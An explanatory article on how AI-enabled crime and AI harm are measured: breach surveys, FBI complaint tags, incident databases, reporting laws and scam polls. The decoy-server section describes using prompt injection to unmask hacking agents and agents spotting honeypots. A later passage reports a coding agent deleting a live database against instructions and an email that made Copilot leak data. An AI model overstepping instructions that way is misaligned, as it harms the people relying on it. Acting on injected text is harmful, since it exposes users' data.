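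The victims decided which attacks counted as involving AI. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), organisations "reported experiencing" AI-generated attacks. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* also describes the figure as the share of attacked organisations that reported an "AI-driven" attack. "Enabled", "driven" and "generated" suggest very different roles for AI, from correcting an email to running the whole operation. A security manager answering the question may be relying on logs, or only on an impression that the attack was unusually polished.

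ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* gives the previous year's figure as 16%, which is consistent with a 56% increase to 25%. But ITPro quotes IBM's 2025 figure as a share of "data breaches", while the 2026 figure is a share of malicious breaches. If the 2025 denominator included accidental breaches, part of the increase comes from excluding them in 2026.

The mix of attack types also changed. In 2025, AI-generated phishing made up 37% of the AI attacks and deepfake impersonation 35%. In 2026, deepfakes made up 45%, and phishing and AI-enabled malware 19% each, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. The table shows these percentages multiplied by the overall shares, which assumes that the two years are comparable and that each attack belongs to one type.

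| Type of AI attack | Share of breaches, 2025 | Share of breaches, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake impersonation | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| AI-generated phishing | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| All other types | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Total | 16% | 25% |

On these figures, deepfake breaches doubled while AI phishing became slightly less common. The decline in AI phishing would be odd if AI-written malicious email kept spreading as it had up to April 2025. One explanation is that victims recognise the two at different rates. A company that learns its director never made a video call has good reason to suspect a deepfake, but a well-written phishing email could just as well have been written by a person. Greater awareness of deepfakes could also explain part of the doubling.

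IBM reports that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) treats the difference as a cost that AI adds to each breach. But some of the difference may come from which industries were attacked, because the AI attacks were most concentrated in financial services and energy, and breaches in financial services cost $6.3 million on average. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly reported $6 million as the global average for all breaches.

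IBM also found that about one in five organisations reported a breach of their own AI models or applications. This figure is easily confused with the one in four, but it counts breaches in which AI was the target, whether or not the attacker used AI.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a server set up to attract attackers. It has no legitimate users, so almost every attempt to get in comes from an attacker or a program run by one. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research used such servers to look for AI agents that hack on their own. They recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months and identified eight potential AI agents.

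To tell AI agents apart from other attackers, the researchers used prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model may treat as an instruction. A conventional bot follows a fixed script and ignores the text, but an AI agent may obey it and reveal that it is an AI. A human intruder could also follow the instruction, so the researchers measured response times as well, since a model can read and answer faster than a person.

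Unlike email and breach studies, this design has a denominator that includes failed attempts. The server logs every attempt, successful or not and with or without AI, and no victim has to notice or report anything. Eight in 8.13 million is about one in a million. Because AI agents have improved so quickly, a trial from 2024 is best treated as a baseline, not as an estimate of the present rate.

Even for 2024, the rate is uncertain, because a false alarm rate of one in a million would be enough to produce all eight detections. This is presumably why Reworr and Volkov call them "potential" agents. Counting attempts rather than attackers may also make AI look rarer than it is, because conventional bots try passwords repeatedly. If the average bot made 10,000 attempts and each agent made one, the 8.13 million attempts would come from about 813 bots, and the eight agents would be about 1% of all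 attackers.

A honeypot of this kind can detect only agents that visit it and react to the bait. A conventional bot whose code was written by AI behaves like any other bot. Attackers targeting a particular company have no reason to visit a random server. Some agents can also recognise a honeypot. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind AI-run attacks, cites an AI hacking tool that correctly identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs and 19% of the time when it didn't. Xie and colleagues, also cited there, let attacking agents skip any server that looks like a decoy.

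The count could therefore fall while attacks increase. *Say Shibboleth* describes other defences that use planted text to disrupt attacking agents or break into the attacker's own computer. As these defences become more common, attackers have more reason to build agents that ignore planted text, and Reworr and Volkov's honeypot would record such agents as ordinary bots.

### Percentage rises without a base

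CrowdStrike (2026), a large security company, announced in February 2026 that "AI-enabled attacks" had risen by 89% in 2025. The executive summary of its report instead describes an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", which may include attacks in which those groups did not use AI.

The second measure can rise without any change in what attackers do. Suppose a company tracks 100 groups that each carry out ten attacks a year. Its analysts know that ten of the groups use AI in the first year, and 19 in the second. The company's count of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rises 90%, from 100 to 190, even if all 19 groups had used AI from the start. The analysts could have learned about the other nine from an AI company's report on banned accounts. If CrowdStrike's analysts learned about some groups this way, its figure partly repeats what the AI providers found.

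Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* uses both wordings, first reporting that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled and then quoting the phrase about adversaries. It adds that CrowdStrike's researchers say attackers mostly use AI to improve existing methods, so many of the attacks might have happened without it.

An 89% rise also means little without the starting number. It could be a rise from 9 attacks to 17, which a few newly discovered incidents would account for, or from 9,000 to about 17,000. Even 17,000 could be a small share of all attacks, and readers need to know that share to judge how much harm involves AI.

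*The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, gives AI adoption in crypto crime a score of 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. The index covers scams, hacking, ransomware and drug dealing. TRM scores each on how common AI use is, how many stages of the crime involve AI, and how advanced the use is, then combines the three scores into a weighted total. Where AI use can't be measured directly, the firm's experts assess it.

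The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026), like TRM, describes the latest change in TRM's score as a 40% rise in adoption. The score rose by about 40% a year, but only one of its three components measures how common AI use is, so the rise doesn't mean that 40% more criminals use AI or that 40% more crimes involve it. If investigators found that scammers had begun using AI to launder money as well as to write messages, the score would rise even if the number of AI-assisted scams stayed the same. TRM also counts a capability in a given year only if a dated source shows that it existed by then, so the score depends partly on how much researchers and journalists publish.

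TRM's data on scam reports come closer to measuring prevalence. Reports in which AI was part of the scam have grown about 13-fold since 2022. Mentions of AI in the reports grew about 25-fold, but many came from victims who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool to look into a scam they had already encountered, so a keyword search would overstate the growth.

TRM calls even this figure a conservative minimum, because many victims never realise that a scammer used AI. However, it also counts scams that merely advertise AI, such as fake "AI trading" bots, which a fraudster can promise without using any AI. Of the crypto scams with active websites, 17% claim to sell AI products. The share of reports in which scammers used AI could therefore be higher or lower than TRM's figure.

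Losses are even less stable than counts. Reported losses from AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM warns that the starting figure was very small and that a single large report drove the increase. In hacking, 4% of the incidents in the first half of 2026 accounted for about 75% of the money stolen, so incident counts and total losses can easily move in different directions. Losses also don't always rise with AI adoption. TRM finds that most ransomware operations use AI to phish and break in, yet total ransom payments were flat or slightly down in 2025.

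## Complaints to police and databases of incidents

Police complaints come from people who have lost money or suffered abuse, so they cover harm that security firms rarely see. But victims mention AI only if they think of it, and most incident databases depend on news coverage.

### The FBI's AI tag

The FBI takes complaints about online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first to tag complaints that involve AI, so the AI figures can't be compared with earlier years. The tag covers 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) and $893 million of $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

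The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints where they see fit and add details, but they start from what the complainant wrote, and a complainant who never suspected that a voice was cloned won't mention it. Complaints may also mention AI only because the scammers advertised it or the victim used a chatbot to check an offer, as in the scam reports that TRM Labs studied. The FBI's definition doesn't exclude these complaints.

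The tag is far more common in some crimes than in others.

| Type of crime | Complaints with the AI tag | Share of all such complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
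| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI losses, or 71%. IC3's brochure reports $8.6 billion in total investment fraud losses for 2025. According to the FBI, the gap between the two figures shows that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That is probably true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraud involved no AI.

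Business email compromise provides better evidence that victims fail to notice AI. Only 0.5% of those complaints have the AI tag, whereas Hao and colleagues estimated that AI wrote at least 14% of such emails by April 2025. The first figure is a share of complaints and the second is a share of emails caught by a filter, but the gap is more than 25-fold. Unless AI-written emails fool far fewer people than human-written ones, most victims of AI-written ones either didn't notice the AI or didn't mention it.

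The average loss is about $40,000 in tagged complaints and $20,700 in all complaints, mostly because the mix of crimes differs, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles the damage. Investment fraud, where losses are very large, makes up 19% of tagged complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The average loss in tagged investment fraud complaints is about $145,000, compared with $118,500 in all investment fraud complaints. In romance fraud, the average loss is smaller in tagged complaints than in all complaints. The mix is also uncertain, because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 tagged complaints.

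The tag appears on 2.7% of complaints from people under 18 but 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. Scammers may use AI less often against older people, older people may be less likely to recognise it, or the two groups may suffer different crimes. The older group still reported $352 million in AI losses, about 39% of the total.

Some people file more than one complaint. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, but its complaint counts can include the same victim twice.

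Many more victims never complain to the FBI. To account for them, the Consumer Federation of America multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by about seven, which gives $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation uses about the same factor for AI fraud as for online crime in general, so it doesn't separately adjust for people who complained but didn't mention AI.

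### From a news story to a database entry

Three public databases collect cases of AI harm in general, mainly from the news. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, relies on volunteers to submit articles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* explains that human editors check whether each submission meets a threshold for AI involvement, then combine all the articles about one event into a single incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

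The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of editors to scan news in many languages and group articles about the same event. The monitor also collects "hazards", events that could have caused harm. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The third database, AIAAIC, has human editors and includes "controversies" about algorithms and automation as well as incidents.

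The choice of database can greatly change a count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates, so some incidents may have been in more than one database. Even so, someone who searched only the AI Incident Database could have concluded that such incidents were rare.

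All three can miss a case at several points. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that journalists cover only some incidents and that volunteers don't submit all of the coverage. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that deceive their users, points out that news coverage favours novel, emotional or fatal cases. Journalists are less likely to cover technical failures that kill nobody.

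Fame also affects which companies appear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products have more users than a smaller rival's, and reporters recognise its name, so a higher count doesn't mean its products are more dangerous.

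Often nobody knows whose model was involved in an incident. Booth found that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 have an unknown developer. Atherton explains that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters name Meta but not the tool that made the scam. This makes it very difficult to match these incidents to the AI companies' own records of misuse.

### What counts as one incident

An entry in an incident database can cover one victim or thousands. Stanford HAI describes a wave of scams in which fraudsters used deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him, and a set of fake shopping sites that appeared after the US retailer Joann Fabrics went bankrupt. Counting each of these as one incident gives it the same weight as a single person's loss.

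Counting articles instead would create the opposite problem, because a famous case produces many of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidate records, of which 487 remained after it merged 115 duplicates. Court records also need duplicates merged. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* checked a database of AI lawsuits and found four disputes listed twice, including a defamation claim against OpenAI filed in both a state and a federal court.

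Cases are harder to count when one article summarises many of them. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which their software counted as between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

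Only six of the 12 entries were about individuals. Three described safety tests in which researchers got harmful replies from chatbots, and three were summaries, one based on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of users. Entries grew sixfold between the two years, while cases grew at least five-thousandfold. An analyst who used the larger case total to check OpenAI's estimate might be comparing that estimate with OpenAI's own figures.

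Mengesha and colleagues treat a database count as a firm minimum, reasoning that the true harm can't be smaller than the recorded harm. That holds only if every entry describes something that happened to a real person. Some entries may describe safety tests instead, and an entry's summary may include an estimate that is too high.

Databases of AI agents' failures have a similar problem, because many of their entries are demonstrations. In July 2025 a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but no customer suffered a documented loss. The Agent Incident Registry includes both and labels only the first as realised harm. Of its 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm.

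The share of records that involve realised harm, 38%, depends on the mix of sources. Realised harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and accidents in ordinary use, but in only five of the 285 that came from research demonstrations or from experts reporting flaws to vendors. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall without agents becoming any safer. The 38% is therefore not the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone, and the effect of the source mix is one reason why the compilers decline to estimate prevalence.

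### The AI Index series

The AI Index charts the AI Incident Database's totals each year. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives totals of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Before 2022, the total was under 100 a year. The last two increases were each about 55%, but harm may have grown at a different rate, because the totals also depend on how much people use AI and how closely the press follows it.

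Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny. According to Booth, reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Discrimination by algorithms may have become less common, or reporters may have shifted their attention to deepfakes and chatbots.

By contrast, a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among these organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey and the database cover different events, since few internal company failures reach the news. The survey suggests that, at least within companies, incidents increased at organisations that already had them rather than spreading to new ones.

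The newest totals are provisional because the database's editors keep adding late-reported incidents to past years. A recent year can therefore appear to have had fewer incidents than it did. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows a method from disease surveillance that estimates the usual delay between an event and its report, then uses that delay to predict how many recent events have yet to be reported. The model also divides the count by a measure of exposure and uses Google search trends to adjust for public attention.

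Adjusting for attention can remove part of a real increase in scams. People search for deepfake scams more when newspapers write about them, but also when more people fall victim to them, so a model that attributes every surge in searches to publicity would subtract too much.

### Incidents per unit of use

Williams and Scurrell take the rising totals as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper by insurance researchers, uses the same database but is more optimistic. It finds that use has grown much faster than incidents, which suggests that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

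The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, Anthropic's disclosures about bans and child abuse material, and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index combines user counts, message counts, computation and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index rose to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

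The paper's appendix examines the bias in each series. Public attention inflates the AI Incident Database's counts, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, which lowers the counts. The researchers suspect that this under-reporting has a much larger effect than public attention.

The two companies' figures depend on how much each company spends on detection, and they include harm it prevented. OpenAI's series can count the same content more than once if several users report it. Anthropic's has no data on bans for 2023, and the researchers estimated part of 2024 by projecting later figures backwards. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win, and a claim in a lawsuit is not a proven harm.

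The researchers argue that counting prevented harm makes their result cautious, because it inflates the number of incidents. But growing under-reporting lowers that number. If the share of incidents recorded by journalists and volunteers fell by 80% between 2023 and 2025, the ratio would also fall by 80% without any improvement in safety.

The paper tests its result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio falls in 44 of 45 versions. The exception is the version without the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, in which incidents rise to 145.8 times their starting level. The researchers attribute that to the missing company data for 2023. The test shows that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but it can't rule out a weakness that several series share, such as harm becoming less likely to reach the press or the courts.

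One of their comparisons uses incident and usage data from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's count of content reports and actions grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by only 12.5%. The combined ratio more than halved each year on average. Better detection could explain why OpenAI's ratio fell so little, but this comparison is much weaker evidence than the combined ratio that each use of AI is becoming safer.

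### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Drug regulators also work with voluntary reports. A doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it, but many don't, and the regulator has no reliable count of the unreported cases. Dividing the number of reports by the number of patients taking the drug would therefore not give the true rate of side effects.

Regulators can still look for a signal, a combination of drug and reaction that appears more often than expected. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors have sent in 1,000 reports about one drug and 50 of them (5%) describe liver damage. Of 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 1,000 (1%) describe liver damage, so it is five times as common in reports about this drug. If doctors report only one reaction in 20, the ratio is still five, as long as they don't leave out this particular combination unusually often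 or unusually rarely.

Publicity can break that condition. If newspapers blame the drug for liver damage and doctors respond by reporting four times as many of those cases, the 50 reports become 200 and the ratio rises from 5 to about 17, although no more patients have fallen ill. A regulator should therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, using medical records that show how many people took the drug and what happened to them.

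The same calculation works on the FBI's complaints. The AI tag appears on 6.0% of investment fraud complaints and 1.9% of all others, a ratio of about three. That is a good reason for investigators to look more closely at AI in investment fraud. It doesn't show that 6% of investment scammers use AI, and part of the difference may come from scams that only advertise AI. Scam victims are also less likely to know whether AI was used than doctors are to know which drugs a patient took.

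Reporting systems in other industries catch a far larger share of incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examine nine industries, including medicines and aviation. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reach the aviation authority's reporting systems. One central system receives most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

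Voluntary reports may not be enough to estimate how often incidents happen, even in aviation. *The Agent Incident Registry* cites NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation, whose operators say its reports cannot show the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

### What companies have to report

AI companies know about failures that never reach the press, but they have good reasons not to disclose them. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would share their records, but this has largely not happened. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar cases were pending. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports,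 which serve some of the same purposes without being labelled as records of harm.

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them. A company that fears a fine will not volunteer information to the agency that imposes it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

A few laws require reporting. The table follows the summary by Mengesha and colleagues, updated for an amendment to the EU's AI Act. The amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

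| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | High-risk duties start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
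| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | From 2027 |

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with compulsory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies that offer generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government. The two teams may disagree only about whether an illegal output counts as an incident.

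Most of the harm in police complaints falls outside these laws. A scam that uses a cloned voice to take someone's savings does not count as a catastrophe under the California and New York laws, and neither does a fake nude of a pupil shared by classmates. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that it still excludes many harms most people would consider serious. The EU duties also fall on those who supply or deploy certain systems, and a scammer running an open-weight model at home will not file a report.

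The reports that companies do file may not help researchers much either. The EU Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, according to *Scheming in the wild*, while many news-based databases take longer to add one. But the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. California and New York also don't require publication.

In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define terms such as "incident", "hazard" and "misuse" and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor expects a political fight over the definitions and thresholds. He recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for collecting them and companies object less. Cases such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user would then have to wait, because they are not security incidents.

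## Surveys of the public

Survey researchers can ask every victim in a sample about AI, including those who never went to the police. The results depend heavily on how they choose the sample and word the questions.

### The Gallup survey

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026 about scams during the previous year. The respondents belong to a standing panel that Gallup recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers. This makes them a probability sample, meaning Gallup knows roughly how likely each adult was to be chosen and can calculate a margin of error, which is ±1.6 percentage points for the whole sample.

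A large number of responses does not make up for a lack of random selection. Neighbourhood Watch (2026), a British crime prevention network, collected 21,003 responses to its cybercrime survey, four times as many as Gallup, and 38% of respondents had been victims. The network warns that nobody can calculate the sampling error or draw conclusions about the population from these responses. If victims were more willing than others to take part, collecting another 20,000 responses in the same way would not reveal it.

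Gallup defined a scam as deceiving someone into losing money, which excludes identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless the criminal personally tricked the victim. 6% of adults, or about 15.1 million people, said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, and another 4% said someone else in their household had. Gallup estimates the total loss at $68 billion. Respondents said 12% of the scams included "AI or a deepfake".

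Some features of the questionnaire lower the estimates. Respondents described only the scam that cost their household the most, so the survey doesn't count any others. Someone who lost $50 while their spouse lost $500 would not appear among the 6%. The survey also leaves out scams against children and teenagers.

The Stop Scams Alliance brought together the funders, which include JPMorganChase, Navy Federal Credit Union, the American Bankers Association Foundation, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, AT&T, Somos, Meta, Match Group, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Netcraft and M3AAWG, an industry working group on messaging abuse. Gallup states that the conclusions are its own, but several funders have a stake in them. Associated Press' *What to know about the AP/FRONTLINE investigation into scam victims* (2026) notes that British financial firms generally have to reimburse customers whom scammers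 trick into sending money, and that Australia can make digital platforms compensate victims. American banks and platforms could face similar rules.

### How the question changes the answer

Other surveys of US adults produce very different figures. The table includes a February 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published as *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports further results from that poll. The table also includes a survey by AARP, an organisation for older people, from *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), and a Pew Research Center survey, from Marketplace's *73% of U.S. adults have been hit with online scams* (2025).

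| Survey | What respondents said had happened to them | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | A scam led them to give away money | 17% |
| Gallup | A scammer deceived them into losing money at some time in their adult life | 24% |
| AARP | They lost money to fraud | 38% |
| Pew | They experienced online scams or other fraud | 73% |

"Fraud" is broader than "scam", since it can cover a stolen card number, and someone can experience an online scam without losing anything. But the first two questions are similar, and both pollsters used probability samples. Their figures for attempted scams are even further apart. Gallup found that 41% of adults encountered one every day, while AP-NORC found 58%. Sampling error is far too small to explain the 17-point gap, so the cause is probably the wording, question order or interview method.

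F-Secure, a security firm that sells protection, estimates that 40 million Americans fell victim to scams over 12 months, according to TechRadar's *Scams are getting so much more efficient*. That is more than two and a half times Gallup's estimate of 15.1 million. A reader would need F-Secure's definition of a victim to tell whether the two estimates conflict.

### Whom the victims told

Respondents to the Gallup survey said that victims had reported 79% of the scams to at least one organisation, but few victims told the federal government.

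| Reported to | Share of scams |
|---|---|
| Bank or other financial institution | 55% |
| Payment app | 25% |
| State or local police | 18% |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 10% |
| Federal law enforcement | 7% |
| FTC or federal law enforcement | 13% |

Among victims who didn't report to anyone, 75% didn't think a report would help them get their money back, and 58% were unsure where to report.

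Victims reported to the federal government 3% of scams that took less than $125, 11% of those that took between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those that took $2,000 or more. Federal data therefore cover a larger share of the money lost than of the victims. The $15.9 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FTC in 2025 is about 23% of Gallup's total, though the two totals don't cover exactly the same kinds of fraud. If scammers who use AI take more money from each victim, their scams will be overrepresented in federal complaints, even if victims rarely notice the AI.

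Only 59 respondents described a scam that the victim had reported to the federal government, so these rates are imprecise. The margin on the 13% is about ±3.5 points. AP-NORC found that 15% of victims had told federal law enforcement, about twice Gallup's 7%. AP-NORC also counted people who gave away only personal information, and it didn't limit the scams to a single year. People who think back over their whole lives may choose the scam they remember best, which is likely to be a serious one. The shares of victims who told a bank were much closer, at 55% in Gallup's survey and 58% in AP-NORC's.

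### How little the 12% settles

Of the 472 household scams, 12%, or about 57, included AI or a deepfake. Gallup gives a margin of error of ±5.2 points for results from this group, but that applies to a share of 50%. At 12%, the margin is about ±3.4 points, which gives a range of roughly 9% to 15%.

Mistakes by respondents could matter far more. Gallup relied on them to judge whether a scammer had used AI, and acknowledges that AI is hard to detect. About four in ten were also describing a scam on someone else in their household. The Rogan-Gladen correction shows how much the true share of scams that used AI depends on two unknown rates: how often victims recognise AI when scammers use it, and how often they report AI when scammers didn't use it. Each cell of the table gives the true share that would produce Gallup's 12%.

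| | 5% of other victims wrongly name AI | 10% of other victims wrongly name AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of AI scam victims recognise the AI | 28% | 10% |
| 50% of AI scam victims recognise the AI | 16% | 5% |

All of these error rates are plausible, yet the highest result is more than five times the lowest. Sampling error widens the range further. The 28% could be anywhere from about 14% to 42%, and the 5% from zero to about 13%.

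The true share also depends on what it means for a scam to "include" AI. If this covers emails that a chatbot only corrected, the share of victims who recognize the AI could be well below 30%. If 15% recognized it, and 5% of other victims wrongly named AI, the true share would be 70%. On the other hand, some respondents may have said yes because the scammer was advertising a fake AI investment product.

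AARP found that 64% of adults are confident they can spot AI-driven scams, and warns that this confidence may give them a false sense of security. But an overconfident victim could make either error, so the finding doesn't show which is more common.

Gallup's 12% is more than five times the 2.2% of FBI complaints that mention AI. The two figures cover different crimes, but part of the gap probably comes from Gallup's questionnaire, which listed AI among several features a scam might have. This list reminds victims of details they would not have put in a complaint, but it also encourages them to guess when they don't know whether AI was used.

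### False positives in surveys of rare events

When a survey asks about a rare event, mistaken answers can outnumber true cases, just as a classifier's false alarms can. A well-known example is the dispute over how often Americans use guns in self-defence. The National Academies compared two surveys from the 1990s. The official National Crime Victimization Survey, which covered about 100,000 people, produced an estimate of 116,398 incidents a year, while a private telephone survey of 4,997 people produced one of about 2.5 million.

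Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarises the work of David Hemenway, a public health researcher who argued that false positives could explain the higher figure. Suppose that five people in a sample of 5,000 really used a gun in self-defence during the year. If 1% of the other 4,995 wrongly say they did, because they misremember the date, exaggerate or invent a story, they add about 50 cases, and the survey finds about 55 instead of five.

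Defenders of the higher estimate reply that many people who use a gun in self-defence are carrying it illegally, so they have good reason to keep quiet. But if all five people in the example stayed silent, the survey would still record 50 false cases. The defenders would need to show that far fewer than 1% of other respondents wrongly say yes.

The official survey limits false positives by asking about self-defence only after a respondent has reported a crime. Most people never get the question, so they can't answer it wrongly. But the survey also misses anyone who used a gun in self-defence and didn't report one of the listed crimes.

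Gallup's question about AI has similar protection, because only respondents who had already reported a scam answered it. The 6% who said they lost money to a scam in 2025 is less secure, because that question went to the whole sample. If 1% of non-victims wrongly said they had lost money that year, they would account for about one of the six points, and if 3% did, they would account for about half. People could easily get the year wrong, since 24% of adults have fallen for a scam at some time and some may have misremembered one from late 2024 as happening in 2025.

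The FBI's records provide a rough check. If victims reported 7% of scams to federal law enforcement, 15.1 million victims would have made about 1.06 million reports. The FBI's complaint centre received about a million complaints in 2025, but many concerned crimes that Gallup excludes. Respondents may therefore have overstated how often they lost money or how often they reported it. This evidence is weak, because the 7% has a margin of error of almost three percentage points and some victims may have reported to another agency.

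Combining Gallup's percentages suggests that about 0.7% of adults, or 1.8 million people, believe they personally lost money to an AI scam in 2025. This assumes that the 12% also applies to scams against the respondents themselves. If a pollster instead asked every adult directly about AI scams and 1% wrongly said yes, those wrong answers would outnumber the 1.8 million.

### Loss totals that rest on a few answers

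Estimates of money lost can also depend heavily on one or two answers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of the FTC's 2006 identity theft survey. The agency discarded the answers of two of the nearly 5,000 respondents, one of whom had claimed $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property". Including both would have added $37.3 billion to a national estimate of $15.6 billion.

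Errors in reported losses don't average out, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. Even accurate answers can skew the estimate, because a few victims lose far more than the rest and a sample may contain too many or too few of them.

Each person in Gallup's sample represents about 52,000 adults on average, so a single loss of $100,000 adds about $5 billion to the national total. The Associated Press interviewed 58 scam victims, at least one of whom lost $4 million. If one of Gallup's respondents had lost that much, the national total would have risen by about $207 billion, three times the published figure.

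A mean far above the median is a warning sign. In slides on their paper, Florêncio and Herley warn that when the mean is more than three times the median, a tiny fraction of respondents accounts for most of the estimate. The highest ratio among the surveys they list is 9.7. Across all the scams in Gallup's survey, the mean loss was $5,578 and the median was $500, a ratio of about 11.

The ratio doesn't show that anybody lied. Gallup reports that half of the losses were between $125 and $2,000. If those are the middle half, a lognormal distribution fitted to them, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, would have a mean of about $4,100. A mean of several thousand dollars is therefore roughly what we would expect from the ordinary losses. But the largest 1% of losses, about five people's answers in Gallup's sample, would make up almost 40% of the money.

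Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring surveys that don't disclose the median. Gallup discloses it, and also gives a 95% interval of $33 billion to $114 billion for its $68 billion total. That total is based on a mean of $4,371 among the about 300 respondents who were victims themselves.

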